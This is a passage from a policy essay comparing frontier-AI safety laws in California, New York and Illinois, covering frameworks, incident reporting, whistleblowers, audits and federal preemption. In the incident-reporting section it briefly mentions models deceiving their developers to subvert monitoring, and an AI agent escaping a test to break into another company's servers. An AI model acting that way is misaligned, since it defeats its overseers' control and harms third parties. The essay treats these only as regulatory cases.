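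RAND also recognised the opposite danger, that a company would work through somebody else's list and neglect its own weak points. It said its benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe their levels as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". Lists also become outdated. A law passed in 2024 that required SL4 would have required confidential computing before that technology was ready for production use.

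The case for requiring specific security measures by law is strongest at the lower levels. Experts agreed about SL1 and SL2, and the measures are ordinary good practice that any frontier developer should have, so a legislature could require them with little risk of being wrong. At SL4 and SL5, where protection matters most, the experts could not agree on what works, so a detailed statute would have legislators decide a question that specialists had not settled. A legislature could instead set a minimum for security spending, which is easy to check, but a company can waste the money.

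The European Code avoids part of this problem by specifying which attackers a company must plan for and letting the company replace the listed measures with equivalents. This seems the most promising approach tried so far, but it depends on officials who can judge whether the substitutes work, and the AI Office has few of them. SB 53 and New York's law require fewer experts because it is easier to check whether a company followed its own written commitments.

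Developers also object that publishing a security plan helps thieves, and they are partly right. A list of which alarms cover which machines would be very useful to an attacker, and at SL4 RAND recommends that companies classify sensitive details of their defences. But a company can disclose which attackers it plans for, how many people can reach the weights and how often outsiders test its systems without revealing how to break in. Even these facts have some value to an attacker, since a foreign government could infer from a plan that mentions only criminals that the company may be an easy target.

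SB 53 and New York's law let a developer redact whatever it must to protect public safety, national security, or its own cybersecurity and trade secrets. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Redaction protects the developer's defences but weakens public scrutiny, because readers cannot tell whether the hidden text describes excellent or poor security.

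Someone trustworthy therefore has to read the full version. Under SB 1047, the attorney general and an auditor would have read it. In Europe, the AI Office receives model reports without redactions unless national security law requires them. In Illinois, an auditor will read the full version, and the developer must publish the auditor's redacted report and send it to the state, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Each extra reader is also another target, because spies interested in frontier developers would also be interested in an office that holds several developers' security plans.

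## 2025: California turns to disclosure with SB 53

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of researchers for advice, and they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53, which put several of the report's recommendations into law.

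SB 1047 would have let courts block dangerous releases and award damages for harm. Li's group started instead from the problem that developers know far more about the dangers of their models than the officials who might regulate them. It compared this with the tobacco industry, where companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for public statements that stressed the uncertainty. The group added that it was not accusing AI companies of the same motives.

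The group concluded that governments should require companies to disclose early what they know. Someone independent should then check the disclosures, because a company can mislead the public even when good evidence exists. The group called this "trust but verify". It wanted developers to publish their safety and security practices and the tests they run before release. It also recommended incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and protection for outside researchers, since a company's terms of service may allow it to ban people who test its models for dangers. It did not recommend a ban on release or new liability rules, and it expected developers with good, independently checked practices to face fewer lawsuits.

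Much of the group's newest evidence of danger came from documents that companies had chosen to publish. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic reported adding safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. No American law required either company to publish these findings. These examples support mandatory disclosure better than the tobacco comparison does, because they show that developers already have information lawmakers need.

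### What fell out of the bill

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the disclosure duties in July 2025, and Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, adopted the phrase "trust-but-verify" for it. An Assembly committee then made the bill stricter. The new provisions included a yearly outside audit of whether each developer followed its own safety plan, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the July hearing. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow.

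Legislators removed the audits from the bill over the summer. A second analysis by the committee's staff, also called *SB 53* (2025) and written for a hearing on 11 September, lists them among the provisions dropped to address opponents' concerns. A witness for Encode AI said at that hearing that the last amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and others, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

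| Subject | Drafts of summer 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | An outside audit every year from 2030 | None |
| Releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk | Publish the reasons for releasing it | No such duty |
| Risks from internal use | Publish the assessments | Send summaries to the state in confidence |
| Theft of weights | Always a reportable incident | Reportable only if death or bodily injury results |
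| Outside testers | Publish how much access they had and any limits on what they could disclose | Publish the extent of their involvement |
| Whistleblowers | Protect employees and contractors | Protect employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Changing who is covered | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

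Other changes broadened the bill. The July draft counted a risk as catastrophic if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators lowered the threshold for deaths and injuries to 50. They also gave some duties to frontier developers with modest revenue, whom the July committee amendments would have exempted entirely.

The biggest loss is the audit requirement. The July draft would eventually have required an outsider to check whether each large developer kept its promises, but the final law gives nobody outside the company that job. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Li, Cuéllar and Chayes were careful to say only that the Act "moves us towards" transparency and "trust but verify".

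### What three firms owe

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets two tiers of developer. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started a training run meant to exceed that number. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer, and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

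The table compares three firms. The first has not trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. The other two have, and their revenues last year were $200 million and $900 million.

| Duty | Below 10^26 | Frontier developer, $200 million | Large frontier developer, $900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | No | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | No | Yes | Yes |
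| Summarise its risk assessments in that report | No | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | No | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about following its framework | No | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers, and tell them their rights | General whistleblower law only | Yes | Yes |
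| Provide an anonymous internal reporting channel | No | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty under SB 53 | No | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish documentation on training data, under a separate law | Yes, for generative AI offered to Californians | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |

The second firm is probably a well-funded start-up. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, more than half its revenue, so investors are probably paying for it. Money from investors doesn't count as revenue, so a company could raise billions and stay in the lower tier until its sales grew. A firm's tier also changes only at the start of a calendar year. If the second firm's revenue rises to $900 million during 2026, its extra duties begin in January 2027.

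The first firm has almost no duties under SB 53, but other California laws still apply to it. The most general one requires it to publish documentation about its training data. The California AI Transparency Act requires companies whose generative AI has more than a million monthly users to mark AI-made images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting them. If the firm runs a companion chatbot, it must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. None of these duties requires the firm to assess catastrophic risk. SB 53 was one of more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

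Some summaries of SB 53 treat the whole Act as limited to developers that meet the revenue test. In a letter quoted in the September committee analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that the bill covered models above the compute threshold only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue. The second firm's column shows why this is wrong. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* also describes the Act as applying to large developers, and it gives the maximum fine as $10 million for repeated violations, a figure not in the final text.

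Wiener himself was imprecise about the lower boundary when he told the September hearing that the whistleblower protections also cover smaller models. They do so only at companies that count as frontier developers. The Act protects a safety engineer at the second firm who reports a danger from one of its small models, but an engineer with the same worry at the first firm must rely on general employment law.

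A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer unless its own use of computing power meets the frontier threshold. The trade groups also wanted the bill to exempt the original developer from duties for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified. Legislators did not add this exemption, so a court may have to decide who must report an incident involving such a model.

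### The framework and the transparency report

In its framework, a large developer has to explain ten things:

- how it uses national and international standards and the industry's best practices;
- what capabilities would make a model potentially catastrophic, and how it tests for them;
- what safeguards it applies in response;
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
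- how it uses outside assessors;
- when it updates the framework, and when it treats a changed model as new;
- how it secures unreleased weights;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
- how its management makes sure that staff follow the framework;
- how it handles risks from internal use, including a model getting around its overseers.

The July draft required descriptions "in specific detail", but the final Act does not. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

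Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller frontier developer's report could fit on one page and need not mention danger. It must give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

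A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. It can put the summary in a system card, the technical document that leading developers usually publish with a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that part of the requirement by saying so.

Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of risk from internal use. The Act exempts these summaries from public-records requests and requires the office to show them only to staff who need them. The trade groups called quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that hackers or foreign governments might steal them. The objection to quarterly summaries is weak because the Act lets a company propose another reasonable schedule.

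A bigger weakness is that each company decides how often to do assessments and how thorough to make them. A company whose framework promises one brief assessment a year would have little to send.

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These rules cover blog posts and interviews as well as official documents. They fill a gap that Anthropic pointed out in 2024, when no such rule applied to safety protocols. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake in a test is not a violation.

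### Four kinds of critical safety incident

Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, wrote that the law would strengthen the state's ability to monitor and respond to critical safety incidents. The California Legislature defined four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
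2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Someone dies or suffers bodily injury because of a loss of control of a frontier model.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

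Developers must therefore report stolen weights and loss of control only after someone is killed or injured. A catastrophe can qualify without injuries if it destroys more than $1 billion of property, though a fall in share prices doesn't count. Deception by a model is the only type of incident that developers must report before any harm occurs.

If an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did in 2026, but nobody is hurt, the loss-of-control clause does not apply. The developer has to report the escape only if the agent also deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the agent simply used a gap in those controls, the developer would probably not have to report the escape.

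A developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The trade groups objected, correctly, that a company may not know all the facts after 15 days. But the first report needs only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, and the developer can amend it later.

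Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports and may review those from the public. From 2027 it will publish a yearly summary that does not identify the companies.

Li's group had recommended starting with a narrow definition, because regulators in other fields have received so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones. That is a good reason to leave out minor malfunctions, but not most thefts of weights, which would be rare and important.

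### Protecting the people who would know

Because there is no auditor, the attorney general is most likely to learn of a broken promise from an employee. The Act gives special protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not to journalists. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk.

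An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If she was dismissed, for example, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. The court can order the company to pay her legal fees and can temporarily bar the retaliation while the case continues.

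Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and inform its officers and directors every quarter, except for any officer or director accused in the report.

The trade groups called these rules unnecessary because California already protects employees who report violations of the law. But Li's group had noticed a gap in ordinary whistleblower laws. A company that releases a model without the tests its own policy promises may be acting dangerously without breaking any law, so an employee who reports it may have no protection. SB 53 largely closes this gap at large developers by making it illegal for them to breach their frameworks. The older law should therefore protect even a salesperson who reports the skipped tests.

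Legislators removed the protection for contractors during drafting. Outside specialists hired to attack a developer's model may know the model's dangers better than most of the developer's staff, but this part of the Act does not protect them if they go to the attorney general. Legislators also left out the protection for independent researchers that Li's group had recommended.

### How a voluntary plan becomes binding

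A large developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

Most of the law's force comes from the duty to follow the framework. Suppose the company with $900 million in revenue writes that it will have an outside team test every new model for help with biological weapons. A manager can waive that test while it is only company policy, but once it is in the published framework, releasing a model without the test breaks California law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, said in Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) that developers would define their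 own safety protocols, make them public, "and then they will have to follow them."

The maximum penalty for skipping that test is about ten hours of the company's revenue. The attorney general might argue that each skipped test is a separate violation, but even four penalties would total less than two days' revenue. Bad publicity, awkward questions from customers and evidence for a later lawsuit would probably worry the company more. The penalty must reflect the severity of the violation, which the trade groups overlooked when they objected that $1 million was excessive for a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to correct violations before any penalty.

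SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the firm with $200 million in revenue would break the law by failing to report an incident but would face no fine under SB 53. The attorney general could perhaps use California's general law against unlawful business practices, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. The firm's employees can still sue over retaliation.

### What a developer may lawfully release

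Suppose the large developer discovers that its new model gives expert-level help with making a chemical weapon. Its framework commits it to testing for this danger, adding the safeguards it considers appropriate and having its chief executive review the results. The company does all three. Its filters still miss a third of the dangerous requests, but the chief executive approves the release because a competitor already sells a similar model. The company publishes an honest summary of the tests and the failure rate.

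The company has complied with SB 53. It could even publish the model's weights, unless it had promised not to in its framework. The Act requires the company to report on its risk assessment when it releases the model, but doesn't limit how much risk the model may pose. No official has to approve the release, and the attorney general has no power under the Act to stop it on the ground that the model is too dangerous.

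Legislators deliberately left this freedom in place. Even the stricter July draft only required a developer to explain its reasoning if a release "would pose a catastrophic risk", which implies that the release would be legal. The final version dropped this requirement. The legislature declared in the Act's findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but it did not make due care a legal duty.

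As with promises about security, a more cautious company could face more legal trouble. If it promises in its framework to withhold any model whose filters miss more than 1% of dangerous requests, it would violate the Act by releasing the same model. The company could weaken the promise before the release. If it did so on 1 March and released the model on 10 March, it would have until 31 March to publish the new framework and its justification. A court might hold that the old version bound the company until it published the new one, but the Act does not settle this.

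Complying with SB 53 does not protect a developer from other laws. If someone used its model in an attack, victims could sue the developer for negligence, and its published test results might be their best evidence. This legal risk gives the developer a reason to be careful before release, but also to keep the published summary short.

### The case for disclosure, and what it leaves to the firms

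Disclosure suits a field where regulators do not yet know what to require. A legislature that writes detailed safety rules can choose the wrong tests or make companies keep using outdated ones. If it makes companies publish their methods and results instead, outsiders can compare them, and later lawmakers will have better evidence about which practices to require. Disclosure therefore addresses much of the complaint by Newsom, Lofgren and Eshoo that SB 1047 set requirements before the science could support them.

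The costs are also low, since the largest developers already wrote most of these documents. Anthropic supported SB 53 for this reason, and argued that without it, competition would tempt companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law only partly removes that temptation. A company can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the change and give a reason, so competitors and customers will know.

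Disclosure rules may survive a constitutional challenge more easily than broader controls on what a company must say. Li's group noted that American courts are more willing to uphold compulsory disclosure when the information is factual and uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. A list of tests and scores fits that description fairly well, but a requirement to publish the company's opinion of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe fits less well and could be easier to challenge.

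Political support was also much easier to find. Wiener called SB 53 "very light touch", and the committee approved the final version by 12 votes to 1. When a member asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, he said he could not speak for them. KQED suggested an explanation in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

The main objection is that the regulated companies write the standard themselves. According to the committee's analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. Two companies can find the same danger, respond in opposite ways and both comply. Publicity may shame the company with the weaker response into improving, but only if someone with some influence over it reads and understands its framework. Li's group reported that some scholars call disclosure without consequences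 "transparency washing".

The group's own tobacco example supports this objection. The group concluded that transparency was necessary but not enough without independent checks. Under SB 53, the attorney general and whistleblowers can expose a company that lies or breaks its promises, but they can do little about one that openly promises too little. The audits in the July draft would not have fixed this, because the auditor would have compared the company's conduct with its own plan. Only a minimum standard would have, and in 2025 the legislature had little agreed science to support one that went beyond basic practices such as multi-factor login.

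The trade groups objected instead that the law depends too much on company size. They quoted the warning by Li's group that small firms can build influential and potentially risky models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown. They were right that revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a model that can help make a weapon is no safer because its developer earns little. But Li's group also advised against relying on training compute alone, and suggested using it as a first filter to find companies that deserve a closer look. SB 53 uses compute in roughly that way but then considers the company's revenue, although testing the model's capabilities would be a better way to measure the risk.

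Bauer-Kahan's committee expected the Department of Technology's annual review to correct such mistakes, and the department may recommend a test based on capabilities. But the review covers only the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department has no instruction to consider whether those developers should have to meet a minimum standard or hire an auditor.

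## December 2025 to July 2026: New York, Illinois and the federal challenge to state laws

California's SB 53 does not bar a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and it does not require anyone outside the company to check whether the developer keeps its promises. Legislators in two other states tried to go further. New York's legislature passed a ban on unreasonably risky models in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated its removal. Illinois made outside audits compulsory in July 2026. By then the Trump administration had started to challenge state AI laws in court.

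### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

The bill New York's legislators passed was the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act. It barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused by a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by a model that committed a serious crime with no meaningful human involvement. Deployment included the company's own use of the model, except to develop it, test it or comply with the law. As under SB 1047, a company could have studied a dangerous model but not otherwise used it.

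Under the ban, harm that somebody else did with the model counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A company with 100 million users could argue that an attack by one of them was foreseeable but not probable. An earlier draft published by the New York State Senate required only that the developer had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. That draft also included a yearly outside audit and protection for employees who reported dangers, but legislators dropped both before the final vote.

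Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to replace most of it soon. In her memo, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger safeguards.

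The agreed changes were not yet law in December, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* pointed out at the time, though some accounts from that month describe them as if they were. The text Hochul first signed still contained the ban. The amending bill passed its second chamber on 11 March 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

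This sequence also explains why sources disagree about when the law starts. The original text set the start date at 90 days after the December signing, which was 19 March. The amendment, as published by the New York State Senate, replaced that rule with a fixed date of 1 January 2027. On paper, the original law was in effect for eight days before the amendment, which was too short a time to matter.

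| Subject | Passed in June and signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Small models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No separate rule |
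| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No such rule |
| Safeguards | Put appropriate ones in place | Describe the company's own, and follow the description |
| Tests | Keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them | Publish a summary of the risk assessments and their results |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as catastrophic | 100 or more | More than 50 |
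| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Available to the attorney general | Not in the penalty clause |

Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked specificity is fair for the ban, which used the undefined phrase "unreasonable risk", as SB 1047 had. But it is a poor reason for dropping the duty to keep repeatable test records, which was among the most specific duties in the bill.

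Dropping the rule on distilled models also narrowed the law. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed in the European Commission's example, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the frontier threshold. The original law would therefore have covered some small but capable models that the amended law misses. Covering such models was part of what Newsom had wanted when he vetoed SB 1047.

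A few changes broadened the law. They halved the threshold for deaths and injuries and removed the demanding test for harm caused by other people, though a developer can still argue in court that somebody else was responsible. They also imposed some duties on companies below the revenue threshold, as California does.

### What New York adds to California's model

The amended RAISE Act copies most of SB 53. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found the required contents of the safety framework largely identical. The two laws differ mostly in how the state gets information about developers and what it can do with it.

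New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days from discovering it. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

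A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. It may write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident or copies of frameworks. California's Office of Emergency Services was given no comparable power over developers' disclosures.

New York's office could therefore demand much more information, but the law doesn't clearly let it decide how safe a model must be. In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, introduced a bill that would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks. This suggests he did not expect the office to set them under its existing powers. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows the bill in committee, with no action after 15 May.

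Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company must name everyone who owns, or has owned in the previous five years, at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded company need only name owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, and may fine a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file.

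In Altman's terms from 2023, this is registration and not licensing, since the law gives the office no power to refuse a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous. Ownership information could still be useful, because it might show that a foreign investor has a large stake in a developer, or that one person has a stake in several. The fine for a whole year is only $365,000, about three and a half hours' revenue for a company that takes in $900 million a year.

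The law exempts accredited New York colleges and universities when they do academic research, and it also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. This limit excludes few commercial models, since most developers want customers there. Unlike SB 53, the law has no special protection for whistleblowers.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

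Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation," he said, according to the Daily Herald, but he thought many of them were captive to special interests. The law reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago and other Illinois cities cannot write their own rules.

The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes effect in two stages.

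| From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports with new frontier models | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Summaries of risk from internal use, sent to the state | Hire an independent auditor every year |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | |
| No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | |
| Yearly disclosure of ownership and contacts | |

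During 2027 Illinois will require a large developer to summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but won't yet require it to have a framework. In practice the developer can use the one it already publishes for California.

The final text of the Illinois law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, though summaries of the law disagree about this deadline. A developer has 24 hours to warn a suitable authority of imminent danger to life. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Illinois copied California's definition of an incident, including its gap for stolen weights. The law protects any employee who reports a violation of it in good faith, including employees outside the safety team.

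### Who may audit, and what they check

The developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must be competent, have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety, and follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. A company that grows into a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the duty begins.

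The auditor examines whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the law that covers the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risk and the ban on false statements. The auditor must describe and explain any material departures and recommend improvements in compliance. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. Incident reporting is in a separate section, so an auditor may see how the company plans to handle incidents but does not have to check that it reported them.

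Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact that version too. New York's early draft was stricter, because it would have let officials demand the report with only the redactions that federal law required.

None of this requires the auditor to test a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the checks safety audits "of frontier AI models", which goes further than the law's wording. Akerman, another law firm, says more exactly that the audits determine whether developers follow their own stated protocols.

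The company in the California example kept its promises and honestly reported that its filters missed a third of requests for help with a chemical weapon. An Illinois auditor would probably find that the company complied, even though a team that tested the model would report that it helps people make chemical weapons.

The audit is also less precise when the company's commitments are vague. If a framework says that the company applies "appropriate safeguards", almost any safeguards will pass. New York's early draft would have required companies to state their requirements specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether they had met them. Illinois copied California's looser wording, under which a company describes how it "approaches" each subject. An auditor can criticise a vague framework in its discussion of internal controls, but the law does not require it to fail the company for one.

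### Are the audits worth having?

Supporters argue that a safety plan is of little use if nobody checks it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reporting to independent verification. California relies mostly on employees to reveal broken promises, while Illinois requires an audit every year, whether or not anyone has complained. Managers who expect an audit are less likely to quietly skip a test they promised.

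The trade groups worried that hackers or foreign governments might steal confidential filings made under SB 53. That worry applies more strongly to audits, since an auditor may see the unredacted plans of several companies. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises and bar them from copying documents or taking notes. These precautions protect secrets but make the audit harder, because an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding a year later or to compare this year's controls with last year's.

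The rules for frontier developers are fairly uniform across the three states, although companies also complain about having to follow different rules in each state, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state AI laws. The three states use almost the same definitions and require the same framework, so a company can write one document with New York's level of detail and report every incident within 72 hours. Only Illinois adds the cost of the audit.

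That cost is unlikely to trouble a company with over $500 million in revenue. A $2 million audit would cost the company with $900 million in revenue about 0.2% of that amount. But the fine may be too low to make companies comply. Under the text that the Illinois Senate first passed, a company that failed to hire an auditor would owe at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. A company willing to accept the publicity could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine.

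A shortage of qualified auditors is a more serious problem. The audits that California dropped would not have started until 2030, while Illinois allowed less than eighteen months before audits start. Few companies both train frontier models and earn more than $500 million, so a handful of good teams could do all the work. But those teams need people who understand frontier safety, many of whom work for the developers they would have to audit. Illinois also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the profession has had little chance to agree on any for AI safety frameworks, so two competent auditors could reach different conclusions about the same company.

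Auditors' independence is hard to guarantee, because they have so few possible clients that losing one may mean losing a large part of their business. The ban on financial interests clearly excludes an investor in the developer, but it is less clear whether it excludes an evaluation firm that earns most of its income from testing that developer's models. The audit section also doesn't stop auditors from selling the developer other services, or require the developer to change auditors after some years.

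Financial auditors face the same pressure. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Illinois has no such board for AI auditors, but it requires each audit report to state the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest. Outsiders can criticise these details unless the developer redacts them.

The audits seem worth their modest cost, mainly because they make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan. Correcting a weak plan would require a minimum standard like the one Gounardes proposed.

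### The federal challenge

The president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can preempt, or displace, one by passing a statute on the same subject, and a court can strike one down for violating the Constitution. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* describes the order as setting out a process to discourage, challenge and potentially preempt state AI laws.

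The order set up an AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department. The Commerce Department was to flag "onerous" state laws for the task force by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order named only one state law, which was from Colorado and did not deal specifically with frontier AI. It required those who develop or use AI for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring to guard against discrimination.

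xAI sued to block Colorado's law on 9 April, and the Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. The department's complaint rested on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It objected that the law made an exception for algorithms meant to advance diversity or redress historic discrimination, as the Justice Department explained in its announcement. Proskauer thought this was the first time since the December order that the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

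Colorado gave way before the court ruled on the merits. HR Dive reported that the court granted a joint request to pause enforcement while the state reconsidered the law. Legislators then replaced it with one that drops the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and takes effect in January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026). *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that the administration still singled out the repealed law in a new federal proposal against state AI laws.

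The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence of whether the frontier laws would survive in court, but it does show that a federal challenge can make a state retreat even without a ruling. Illinois was not deterred, and Pritzker signed the strictest of the three state frontier laws less than three months after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case.

The administration has also turned to Congress. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* connects the lawsuit with the National AI Legislative Framework of March 2026, a set of recommendations for a federal law that could displace state laws only if Congress enacted it. Two House members, one from each party, have released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill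 Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. The draft would probably displace much of all three state laws, which regulate companies as developers of models. States might still argue that a duty to report incidents after release concerns a model's use rather than its development.

New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law that does not preempt theirs. New York's office may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reports and send copies to the state. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole law only if that standard includes audits and incident reports at least as strict as its own.

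### Interstate commerce

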